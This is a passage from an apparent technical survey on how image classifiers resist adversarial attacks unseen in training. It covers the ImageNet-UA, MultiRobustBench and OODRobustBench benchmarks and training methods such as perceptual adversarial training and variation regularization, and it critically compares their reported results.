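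Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a calculation that models the set as an ellipsoid. They estimate that the squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. High dimension brings the set much closer in this model, but not close enough to explain why such small attacks succeed, because an L∞ attack of 8/255 can cover a squared distance of only about 3.

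The argument doesn't involve any norm. If it is right, a network with low-dimensional sets should resist many kinds of attack, and a defender could measure dimension without knowing which attack to expect. Salvatore and colleagues compared dimension only with robust accuracy under L∞ attacks, so it remains untested whether dimension also predicts robustness to fog, recolouring or rotation.

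## Benchmarks built from attacks the classifier has not seen

Researchers can withhold some known attacks from the defender and test the classifier on them, as a substitute for attacks that don't exist yet. If the withheld attacks are varied and differ from the ones in training, good results are some evidence that the classifier would also resist future attacks.

ImageNet-UA is a collection of attacks for testing classifiers against attacks they have not seen. Kang and colleagues released the first version in 2019. Their 2023 version has nineteen attacks on ImageNet classifiers, with a CIFAR-10 counterpart for experiments that need less compute. In each of the nineteen, the attacker adjusts the settings of an image effect, such as snowfall or blurring, within a limit, rather than adding L_p-limited noise to the whole picture.

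### Running PGD on the settings of an image effect

In ordinary PGD, the attacker adds $\delta$ to the pixel values. In ImageNet-UA, $\delta$ contains the settings of the effect, called latent variables, and a function $A$ combines the picture and the settings into an altered picture:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=A(x,\delta),\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $p$ is 2 or ∞, depending on the attack. The attacker looks for the settings $\delta$ that maximise the loss $L(\theta, A(x,\delta), y)$. Because $A$ is differentiable, the attacker can calculate how a small change in each setting would affect the loss. PGD then runs as before, except that it adjusts the settings and brings them back within the limit if they exceed it.

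The Pixel attack, which makes a picture look as if it had a lower resolution, is a good example. It divides the picture into blocks, and one setting per block, $\delta_b$, controls how far the pixel values in that block move towards their average, $m_b$. The simplest formula with this behaviour is

$$x'_i=(1-\delta_b)\,x_i+\delta_b\,m_b,$$

so 0 leaves the block alone and 1 turns it into a flat square. Suppose a block has just two values, 0.2 and 0.8, with an average of 0.5. At $\delta_b=0.5$ they become 0.35 and 0.65. To decide whether to go further, the attacker takes the gradient of the loss with respect to each altered value, multiplies it by $m_b-x_i$, and adds up the results. If the gradients are 2 and −1, the sum is $2\times0.3+(-1)\times(-0.3)=0.9$. This is positive, so flattening the block further raises the loss, and the attacker increases $\delta_b$.

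Pixel's L2 limit, which is 5 at the medium level, prevents the attacker from flattening every block. By the formula above, the attacker can flatten 25 blocks completely or 100 blocks halfway, and PGD searches for the blocks where flattening does the most damage.

The gradient search causes most of the drop in accuracy. In one comparison by Kang and colleagues, a random search with 1,000 tries per picture left average accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient search reduced it to 7.2%.

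### The eight core attacks

Testing a network on all nineteen attacks takes a lot of compute, so the main score uses eight, chosen for variety and because they work on both small and large networks. Only Elastic adapts an earlier attack. Each attack has a low, a medium and a high limit. The last column shows how often people in a study correctly classified the pictures at the medium limit.

| Attack | Effect on the picture | Low, medium and high limits | People correct (%) |
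|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Alters the frequency values that JPEG compression stores | L∞: 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 | 93.4 |
| Elastic | Warps the picture smoothly | L∞: 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 | 92.0 |
| Wood | Overlays rings made from concentric sine waves | L∞: 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 | 91.4 |
| Glitch | Greys the picture and shifts colour channels within horizontal bands | L∞: 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 80.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | Overlays coloured polygons | L∞: 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 | 93.0 |
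| Pixel | Averages the colour within blocks | L2: 3, 5, 10 | 92.6 |
| Snow | Adds snowflakes and adjusts the intensity of each | L2: 10, 15, 25 | 90.0 |
| Gabor | Covers parts of the picture with patterned noise | L∞: 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | 93.4 |

The limits of different attacks aren't comparable, because a limit of 15 on snowflake intensities has no equivalent in JPEG frequencies.

The study checked whether the attacked pictures still showed their original class. Four raters labelled each picture by multiple choice, with an option for pictures too corrupted to recognise, and the majority answer counted. People classified 95.4% of the clean pictures correctly and about 91% of the attacked ones, so most attacks left the subject recognisable. Glitch was the exception. Raters judged 16% of its pictures corrupted or ambiguous, so a network's errors on those pictures are weak evidence of poor robustness.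 The raters also had an easier task than a network does, because they knew that one of the labels offered was correct, while a network has to choose among all 1,000 classes.

The benchmark requires defenders to let the attacker compute gradients through the whole model, because earlier defences that only hid the gradients turned out to be ineffective. Defenders also must not use the test attacks to build the defence, but they may tune it on the other eleven attacks, which include Fog, Blur, a Whirlpool distortion and a Prison attack that alters only the bars it draws across the picture.

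### From UAR to UA2

The 2019 score, UAR (Unforeseen Attack Robustness), compares a model with a specialist. For an attack $A$ and a model $M$, it uses six attack sizes:

$$\mathsf{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

$\mathrm{Acc}$ is the model's accuracy under the attack. $\mathrm{ATA}$, the adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy that Kang and colleagues reached at that size by adversarial training on the same attack, with a fixed architecture. Suppose a model classifies 80, 70, 50, 30, 15 and 5% of images correctly at the six sizes, while the adversarially trained models get 85, 82, 78, 70, 55 and 30%. The totals are 250 and 400, so UAR is 62.5. When OpenAI introduced the measure, Kang and colleagues explained that a score near 100 means a model does about as well as a defence designed with advance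 knowledge of the attack. A model with a better architecture could score above 100.

The benchmark uses a wide range of attack sizes because a narrow one can reverse the conclusion. For example, one L2-trained network appeared to resist small Elastic attacks well but failed against large ones. For each attack, the smallest size barely affects a network trained against that attack, while the largest reduces that network's accuracy below 25% or makes the images confusing to people. The summary score, mUAR, is the mean UAR over six attacks: L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor.

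The 2023 score, UA2 (Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy), is simply the mean accuracy over the set $\mathbf{A}$ of eight core attacks:

$$\mathsf{UA2}=\frac{1}{|\mathbf{A}|}\sum_{A\in\mathbf{A}}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f).$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, and each attack has one size, $\varepsilon_A$. The low, medium and high levels are scored separately, and "UA2" without a label means the medium score. The scored set no longer includes L1 and Fog, and now includes Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Pixel. The attacks now try to cause any misclassification rather than a randomly chosen one, which makes the attacker's task easier. The main results also cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, up from 100. The old and new scores are therefore not comparable.

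UA2 is easier to interpret and takes less compute, since adding an attack no longer requires training a series of specialists. But a UA2 of 28% might be close to the best that current methods can do or far below it. Dividing by the specialists' accuracy gave at least a rough reference point.

### Results as of 2023

The table shows accuracy in per cent at the medium level. The L∞ row gives accuracy under ordinary PGD with a limit of 4/255 and doesn't count towards UA2.

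| Test | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, L∞-trained (8/255) | ResNet-50, L2-trained (5) | ConvNeXt-V2-large | ConvNeXt-base, L∞-trained (4/255) | ViT-base, L∞-trained (4/255) | DINOv2 ViT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 87.3 | 76.1 | 76.8 | 86.1 |
| L∞ | 0.0 | 38.9 | 34.1 | 0.0 | 58.0 | 57.1 | 15.3 |
| **UA2** | **1.6** | **10.0** | **13.9** | **19.2** | **22.3** | **25.8** | **27.7** |
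| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 52.6 | 14.3 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 39.1 | 23.8 | 26.3 | 42.6 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 34.4 | 47.9 | 47.2 | 39.7 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 21.4 | 12.9 | 13.8 | 17.7 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 46.2 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 15.5 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 17.2 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 4.0 | 30.2 | 27.1 | 14.2 |
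| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 23.1 | 12.8 | 19.5 | 29.9 |

ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, misclassifies almost every image under attack. Adversarial training helps, even though none of the eight attacks is an L_p attack, but it lowers clean accuracy by about 20 points. The ranking reverses when the attacker chooses settings for the same effects at random instead of searching for them. The ordinary ResNet-50 then keeps 55.2% accuracy and the L2-trained one 43.2%. Much of that difference comes from the L2-trained network's lower clean accuracy.

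Kang and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but the evidence is mixed. With the smallest training limits, L2 and L∞ training gave identical results, with 69.1% clean accuracy and a UA2 of 6.4%. With medium limits, L2 training led by 12.2% to 7.9%, with about 63% clean accuracy in both cases. With the largest limits, it led by 13.9% to 10.0%, but only because of the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L2-trained network averaged 10.2% and the L∞-trained one 10.4%. On CIFAR-10, L2 training led by 45.8% to 41.5%, but that lead disappeared when both networks trained on a much larger set of generated images (51.2% against 51.5%).

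The earlier study gives clearer evidence that stronger L∞ training can reduce robustness to unseen attacks. On 100 ImageNet classes, Kang and colleagues raised the training limit from 4/255 to 32/255. UAR against L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, while mUAR fell from 42.3 to 31.8. A researcher who tested only against L∞ would have chosen the model that did worse on unseen attacks. L2 training reached an mUAR of 50.7, and training on both norms took twice the computation but raised this only to 50.9.

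Networks without adversarial training also improved a great deal over the years. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern convolutional network, has a UA2 of 19.2% with no L∞ robustness. Both size and training method seem to matter. The table compares ConvNeXt models with their V2 successors of about the same size, which add a new normalisation layer and self-supervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from unlabelled pictures.

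| Parameters | UA2, ConvNeXt-V1 (%) | UA2, ConvNeXt-V2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 million | 5.1 | 9.8 |
| 89 million | 9.7 | 14.9 |
| 198 million | 10.6 | 19.1 |

Since the two changes came together, this comparison can't show how much pretraining contributed by itself. Size also has limits: ConvNeXt-V2-huge scored only 17.7%.

DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on a very large collection of unlabeled pictures, has the highest UA2, at 27.7%, but there is reason to doubt this figure. Under PGD with L∞ limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, its accuracy was 16.7%, 15.3% and 14.4%. Quadrupling the limit should reduce accuracy much more than that, as it did for the L∞-trained ResNet-50, which fell from 46.8% to 23.9%. When Kang and colleagues used stronger attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2's accuracy dropped to 0.0% at all three limits, so PGD had evidently missed changes that would fool the model.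 The eight core attacks also search with PGD, so DINOv2's accuracy under those may be too high as well.

### What the average hides

An average accuracy of 27.7% could come from a network that gets about 28% right under every attack, or from one that does well under two attacks and fails under six. DINOv2's accuracy ranges from 14.2% under Snow to 46.2% under Kaleidoscope, and the L2-trained ResNet-50's ranges from 0.3% to 39.7%.

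A single attack can change which model ranks higher. DINOv2 leads the L∞-trained ViT-base by 1.9 points, but without Kaleidoscope it would be behind by 3.3 points (25.1% against 28.3%). Unlike the other attacks, Kaleidoscope hardly needs a search. On a sample of 1,000 pictures, random Kaleidoscope shapes reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.2% to 6.3%, while random Snow left it at 74.8%. A high Kaleidoscope score therefore reflects tolerance of bold coloured shapes more than resistance to a careful attacker. The classifier's errors are still real failures, because people recognise 93% of these pictures.

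If an attacker can choose among the eight attacks, the relevant figure is union accuracy. It can't exceed a model's lowest score, so it is at most 14.2% for DINOv2, 8.1% for ViT-base and 0.0% for ConvNeXt-V2-large. The JPEG attack alone fools ConvNeXt-V2-large on practically every image, though the model has a higher UA2 than either adversarially trained ResNet-50.

### MultiRobustBench

Dai and colleagues built MultiRobustBench to measure both the average and the worst case. They tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks. Three types are L1, L2 and L∞ noise. ReColor shifts colours, StAdv moves pixels slightly, and Elastic and two JPEG attacks come from the first ImageNet-UA. The ninth type limits the LPIPS distance, which compares two pictures by how a network's hidden layers respond to them. LPIPS matches human judgement better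 than L_p norms do.

Their main measure, the competitiveness ratio (CR), resembles UAR. Let $\mathrm{acc}(h,P)$ be model $h$'s accuracy under attack $P$, and let $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$ be the accuracy of a small network, ResNet-18, trained on that very attack. Then

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}=100\times\operatorname*{mean}_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)},\qquad
\mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\times\min_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

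The best average score was 67.76, from a network trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. The best worst-case score was 3.30. Since $\mathrm{acc}^*$ is at most 1, the network with that score classifies at most 3.3% of pictures correctly under at least one of the 180 attacks, while random guessing among ten classes would get 10%. A specialist classifies about 30 times as many pictures correctly under the same attack. But each attack has its own specialist, and one network may not be able to match all of them, so a worst-case score of 100 may be impossible.

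Different models also do best on the two scores. The models with the best worst-case scores had only about 72% clean accuracy, compared with 88.87% for the model with the best average score. Longer training on LPIPS attacks raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, mainly because of Elastic attacks. Adding a million generated images raised the average score to 69.14 but left the worst-case score about the same. Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest, and the best average CR any model reached on Elastic alone was 38.48.

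The benchmark also measures whether accuracy drops suddenly when a familiar attack gives way to an unfamiliar one of similar difficulty. With $s(P)$ for the error of the specialist on attack $P$, the stability constant is

$$\mathrm{SC}=\max\frac{|\mathrm{acc}(h,P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|},$$

where $P_1$ is an attack from training, $P_2$ is any other attack in the test, and their difficulties differ by at most 3 percentage points. Lower is better. If specialists err on 30% and 31% of pictures under the two attacks, and a model falls from 60% to 20% accuracy, the ratio is 40. The leader on average CR has an SC of 1,901, which a 38-point fall would produce if the specialists' errors differed by just 0.02 points. Such a figure depends heavily on small errors in measuring the specialists. A model that trained on few attacks also has fewer pairs from which to take the maximum.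 The MultiRobustBench website accordingly advises comparing SC only between defences with the same training threat model.

### OODRobustBench

MultiRobustBench has too few models to reveal general trends. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 models, most of which they trained themselves. "OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning that test conditions differ from those in training. Half of the benchmark keeps the attack used in training but changes the pictures, for example by using photographs from another source or adding blur. The other half keeps the pictures and uses six unseen attacks: one with a larger limit in the training norm, one in another norm, ReColor, StAdv, and two LPIPS attacks called PPGD and LPA.

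Switching from the familiar attack to the unseen ones lowered average accuracy by 18 percentage points for L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models, 42 for L2-trained CIFAR-10 models and 22 for L∞-trained ImageNet models. These drops depend on the chosen limits. For instance, the L2-trained models were trained on changes of L2 length 0.5 but tested with an L∞ limit of 8/255, which allows much longer changes.

Whether an L_p score predicts robustness to an unseen attack seems to depend on the attack. For each unseen attack, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line from accuracy under the familiar attack to accuracy under the unseen one, and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line explains. $R^2$ was always above 0.7 between different L_p attacks, but close to 0 from L∞ to LPA or StAdv on CIFAR-10. Progress on L∞ robustness is therefore almost no guide to resistance to those two attacks.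 ReColor was an exception among the non-L_p attacks, with a strong correlation. Kang and colleagues likewise found that, among adversarially trained models, L_p robustness correlates with UA2.

Li and colleagues also extended their lines to perfect accuracy under the familiar attack. At that point, the predicted average accuracy under unseen attacks was 52% for L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models, 35% for L2-trained ones and 52% for ImageNet. They conclude that improving L_p robustness with existing methods is unlikely to be enough to protect against unseen attacks. That seems right as a description of the trend, but the exact ceilings are less reliable. The most robust L∞-trained CIFAR-10 model had 70.7% accuracy under the familiar attack, so the line extends far beyond the data, and some of the underlying correlations are weak.

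Individual models can also lie well off the line. Li and colleagues measure this as

$$R'(f)=R_{\text{unseen}}(f)-\beta\big(R_{\text{seen}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the prediction from the fitted line. Hypersphere embedding, a 2020 training method, was about 16 points above it. One network trained this way had 53.8% accuracy under the familiar L∞ attack and 46.2% under the unseen ones. The model with 70.7% under the familiar attack managed only 35.8% under the unseen ones. The hypersphere network ranked 70th by the usual measure and third once unseen attacks and changed pictures counted.

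Larger networks tended to fall below the line, because size improved robustness to the training attack much more than to the others. Dai and colleagues similarly found that, with LPIPS training, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had higher CR than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. By contrast, the ConvNeXt-V2 models, which had no adversarial training, improved with size. A plausible explanation is that a large network can fit its training attack too closely, which can't happen if it trains without one.

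### Real attackers and a public test

None of these benchmarks uses attacks collected from real adversaries. Researchers have fooled classifiers with printed eyeglass frames and stickers on stop signs. Such physical attacks must work from many angles and under changing light. An ImageNet-UA attacker edits a digital file, knows every parameter of the network and runs a new search for each picture. The Snow and Fog attacks imitate weather, which no attacker controls.

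Attacks do much more damage when the attacker has full access to the network. Kang and colleagues tested this by searching for damaging settings on one network and applying them to another. A small vision transformer averaged 69.2% accuracy under random settings of the core effects, 60.0% under settings found on a ResNet-50, and 6.5% when the attacker searched on the transformer itself. A low UA2 is therefore a poor estimate of how often an attacker without the network's parameters would succeed.

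The suite does cover a gap, though. *Position*, a 2024 paper on defending against many kinds of attack, observes that most work on unseen attacks focuses on changes people can't notice. Many ImageNet-UA effects are plainly visible, as a real attacker's sticker would be. A classifier that fails on these effects has a real weakness, but doing well on them doesn't rule out failure against an actual sticker.

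Publishing the attacks also makes it harder to keep them unseen. Even a designer who follows the rules may tune a defence on the eleven spare attacks, and some of these resemble the scored ones. Whirlpool warps a picture much as Elastic does, and Fog is close to Snow. Li and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tested networks trained on several attacks at once. Part of those networks' apparent advantage came from attacks used in both training and testing.

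Scores for newer models are scarce. The benchmarks take a lot of computing power to run. *Position* notes that Kang and colleagues themselves used only eight of their attacks to keep the computation for ImageNet testing manageable, and Li and colleagues left out the ImageNet-UA attacks for lack of computing power. The public MultiRobustBench leaderboards cover only CIFAR-10. The clearest recent use of the ImageNet-UA attacks is *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), which trains networks on single attacks from the suite and tests them on twelve, including all eight core ones. It doesn't provide a UA2 score for a newer pretrained model that could be compared with the 2023 results.

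Training on one of the test attacks can inflate a network's average accuracy. A network trained on Gabor alone had 92.39% accuracy under Gabor, but 2.31% under Elastic and 2.08% under JPEG. Its mean over the eight core attacks works out at 24.3%, and nearly half of that comes from Gabor. Its union accuracy over all twelve attacks was 0.

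## Training experiments aimed at unseen attacks

Adversarial training on one attack leaves a classifier weak against many others, so researchers have tried to train against wider sets of image changes or to make the network less sensitive in general. In most of their experiments, they train several networks by different methods, attack each in ways the new method did not use in training, and compare the results. A good result shows that the new method helped against those attacks at the sizes tested, but it is weaker evidence about untested attacks.

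### Training on a perceptual distance

L2 and L∞ limits match human vision poorly, so a defender can replace them with a better measure of how different two pictures look. Laidlaw and colleagues introduced perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which uses LPIPS, which measures the distance between two pictures by comparing how a network's hidden layers respond to them.

At each position in layer $l$, a convolutional network outputs a list of numbers, one per channel. LPIPS scales this list to length 1, which gives $\hat g_l(x)$. It then divides by the square root of the layer's number of positions, $w_l h_l$, so that large layers don't dominate, and joins all the layers into one long list:

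$$\phi(x)=\left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\dots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right),\qquad d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2.$$

LPIPS measures changes in the pattern of a layer's responses but not in their overall strength. For example, in a toy layer with one position and two channels, if one picture gives (3, 4) and another gives (6, 8), both scale to (0.6, 0.8) and the distance is zero. If the second picture gives (4, 3) instead, it scales to (0.8, 0.6) and the distance is about 0.28.

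Laidlaw and colleagues checked the measure against human judgement by showing people an original picture and an attacked one for a second each and asking whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on seven kinds of attack at three sizes. The share of people who noticed a difference correlated at 0.94 with LPIPS distance computed from the hidden layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier.

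PGD is awkward to run under an LPIPS limit, because no simple formula brings a picture back within it. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) instead charges the attacker for going too far:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\;\; M(\tilde x,y)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;d(x,\tilde x)-\varepsilon\big).$$

Here $M$ is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so a positive value means a mistake. Suppose the limit $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and a candidate picture has $M=3$ at distance 0.7 from the original. With $\lambda=0.01$ its total is 2.998, so the penalty barely affects the search. With $\lambda=100$ the total is −17, and the search moves back towards the original. LPA runs five searches, starting with $\lambda=0.01$ and multiplying it by ten whenever a search ends outside the limit. If the picture is still too far away after that, a final step moves it back within the limit.

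Five searches per picture would make training slow, so PAT uses a cheaper version, Fast-LPA:

1. Add slight random noise to each picture in the batch.
2. Follow the gradient of the LPA formula for a fixed number of steps, raising $\lambda$ towards 10 and shrinking the step size from $\varepsilon$ towards $\varepsilon/10$.
3. Update the network's parameters to lower the cross-entropy on the altered pictures, with their correct labels.

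Fast-LPA has no final step to bring images back within the distance limit, so some training images fall slightly outside it. This is harmless in training but would make the attack unsuitable for testing. LPIPS can use the hidden layers of a fixed AlexNet or of the network being trained. If it uses the network being trained, the distance changes as the network learns.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them against five attacks, with attack sizes set so that people found them about equally noticeable. An ordinary network, with 89.1% clean accuracy, classified at most 2.4% of images correctly under any attack. The table gives the other networks' accuracy in per cent. The union excludes LPA.

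| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColor | Union of five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| PAT, own layers | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet layers | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

The fairest comparison is between L2 training and PAT with AlexNet layers, because their clean accuracies are almost equal. PAT has twice the union accuracy of L2 training. The two networks do about equally well against L∞, L2 and JPEG attacks, so the gain comes from PAT's higher accuracy against StAdv, which moves pixels, and ReColor, which shifts colours.

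On CIFAR-10, PAT's advantage depends on the baseline. Training on L∞ or L2 attacks alone gave a union accuracy of at most 4.6% over four attacks, while training on the worst of all four gave 21.4%, with 84.0% clean accuracy. PAT reached 21.9% with its own layers, at 82.4% clean accuracy, and 27.8% with AlexNet layers, at 71.6%. PAT therefore roughly matched training on all four attacks, in about a quarter of the training time, and did clearly better only with AlexNet layers, where clean accuracy was 12 points lower than with training on all four.

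### Does the perceptual set already contain the test attacks?

Dai and colleagues object that the LPIPS attack is stronger than any attack in PAT's main test and includes a large portion of them. They call an attacker unforeseen only if it can make changes outside the set allowed in training. By that standard, recolouring a picture within the LPIPS limit is a foreseen attack, even if training never used a recolouring attack.

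Laidlaw and colleagues think PAT works because of the overlap, and they offer two pieces of evidence. One is that LPA could break nearly every picture that an L2 or a spatial attack could break, while the sets of pictures broken by the L2 and spatial attacks overlapped only partly. This is weak support, because LPA broke at least 97.6% of pictures on every network in the table above, so the pictures broken by almost any other attack would be among them.

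The better evidence comes from measuring how much each kind of attack changed an image. L_p distances varied enormously across attacks, while LPIPS distances were similar. A single moderate LPIPS limit can therefore cover all five attacks, whereas an L2 or L∞ limit large enough to cover them would ruin training.

The objection and the defence are compatible. PAT does protect against recolouring attacks even if the defender has never written one, which is useful, but the experiment mainly shows resistance to changes that people barely notice. Laidlaw and colleagues themselves place visible patches outside the perceptual set. PAT is far from secure even inside that set, since full LPA reduces the accuracy of its ImageNet networks to 2.4% or less.

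It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from LPIPS. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, kept the idea of charging the attacker for distance but replaced LPIPS with the plain L2 length of the change:

$$\max_\delta\; M(x+\delta,y)-\lambda\|\delta\|_2.$$

They used the same schedule of $\lambda$ for every picture, with five steps instead of Fast-LPA's ten. They also tuned the competing methods to reach similar clean accuracy, about 80% for most CIFAR-10 networks and 70% for most ImageNet ones. Under unseen attacks, their method's average accuracy was 55.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.4% for PAT and 47.7% for L2 training. On 100 ImageNet classes, it was 40.5%, and PAT's was 37.4%.

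Two of the seven unseen CIFAR-10 attacks are random noise and blur, which don't search for a damaging change. Without them, the lead over PAT shrinks from 5.9 to 4.2 points. PAT also did better against StAdv on CIFAR-10, by 45.3% to 41.6%. The "union mean" column in the results is an average over attacks, so the experiment doesn't show which method has the higher union accuracy.

Azizmalayeri and Rohban suggest that the benefit comes from varying the size of the change. PGD with a fixed limit alters every image by about the same amount, whereas an attack with a fixed penalty on size makes large changes to images that the network classifies confidently and almost none to those it already gets wrong. They tested this by reducing the limit in ordinary L∞ training for images on which the network was unsure or wrong. Average accuracy under unseen attacks rose from 40.8% to 44.5%. The same change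 to L2 training added only 0.8 points, so varying the size probably explains part of the gain.

### Penalising unstable features

Variation regularization comes from the theoretical bound that ties the damage from an unseen attack to how far the attacker can move a network's features. Dai and colleagues add that movement to the training loss:

$$\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}L(\theta,x',y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big].$$

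The first term is ordinary adversarial training on the source attack $S$. For the second term, PGD searches for two altered versions of the same picture whose features $h$ are as far apart as possible, and training reduces the distance between those features. In most of the experiments $h$ is the whole network, so the features are the class scores. The attacker alters the picture, unlike in latent adversarial training, where the change is made directly in a hidden layer.

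The penalty helped most where ordinary adversarial training had failed almost completely. A ResNet-18 trained on small L2 changes to CIFAR-10 images had 0.8% accuracy under StAdv, and adding the penalty raised this to 34.4%. Union accuracy over the source attack, larger L∞ and L2 attacks, StAdv and ReColor rose from 0.3% to 11.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. With L∞ training, union accuracy rose from 2.5% to 12.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. On CIFAR-100 with L∞ training, union accuracy rose by only about one point, while clean accuracy fell by six. Accuracy under the source attack rose slightly in seven of the eight comparisons and fell by about two points in the other.

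Adding the penalty to PAT had a much smaller drawback. The results are for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, with AlexNet layers used for LPIPS. The union covers the attacks in the last four columns, and LPA has a limit of 0.5 in every row.

| PAT limit | Penalty $\lambda$ | Clean | Union of four | LPA | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 5.8 | 60.8 |
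| 0.5 | 0.05 | 86.9 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 34.9 | 40.6 | 9.4 | 64.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1 | 24.9 | 29.7 | 31.4 | 37.1 | 44.9 | 80.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 71.6 | 27.8 | 9.8 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5 | 28.8 | 30.8 | 29.4 | 35.1 | 61.8 | 70.7 |

At the larger limit, the penalty triples accuracy under LPA but adds only one point of union accuracy. The network in the third row is probably the most useful. Its union accuracy (24.9%) and clean accuracy (85.1%) are both higher than those from training on the worst of all four attacks (21.4% and 84.0%). However, doubling $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.1 raised its accuracy under StAdv from 9.4% to 44.9%. Because this jump is so abrupt, the result needs to be checked with repeated training runs and a stronger spatial attack before anyone relies on it.

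### Retests with the ImageNet-UA attacks

ImageNet-UA and its CIFAR-10 counterpart are a harder test for these methods because many of their attacks are plainly visible. Two of the eight core attacks aren't entirely new to the methods, though, since JPEG was in PAT's main test and Elastic is adapted from StAdv. Kang and colleagues ran both methods and two others on the suite.

PixMix, one of the two methods, is a form of data augmentation that blends training pictures with fractals and other complex patterns. It involves no attacker, and Kang and colleagues combined it with L∞ training. The other method trains a second network, a noise generator, to produce the changes that best help make the classifier robust to several L_p attacks at once. All figures are percentages.

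| Pictures | Training | Clean | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | 89.3 | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4 | 45.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 84.3 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 1 | 82.3 | 45.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise generator | 88.9 | 51.1 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | L∞, 8/255 | 79.7 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | L2, 4800/255 | 71.6 | 25.0 |
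| ImageNet, 100 classes | PAT | 75.0 | 26.2 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | PAT with variation regularization | 69.4 | 29.5 |

Adding PixMix to adversarial training gave the clearest improvement, raising both clean accuracy and UA2 at both training limits. PixMix without adversarial training reached a UA2 of only 15.0%, though on a smaller network, so the combination matters. Augmentation alone also did little on full ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, had a UA2 of about 6%.

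Kang and colleagues overstate the noise generator's gain in their main text, where they report a rise from 21.4% to 51.1%. The 21.4% comes from a network listed as L2-trained with a limit of 2. Its clean accuracy is 95.5%, almost the same as an ordinary network's 95.8%. In another of their experiments, L2 training with a limit of 1 reduced clean accuracy to 82.3%. The 21.4% network is therefore a poor example of L2 training. An L∞-trained network in the same appendix table scored 39.8%, so the gain over that network is 11.3 points, the figure given in the appendix. The gain over the L2-trained network in the table above is 5.3 points. Plain L_p training on a vast set of generated pictures did as well as the noise generator and gave higher clean accuracy.

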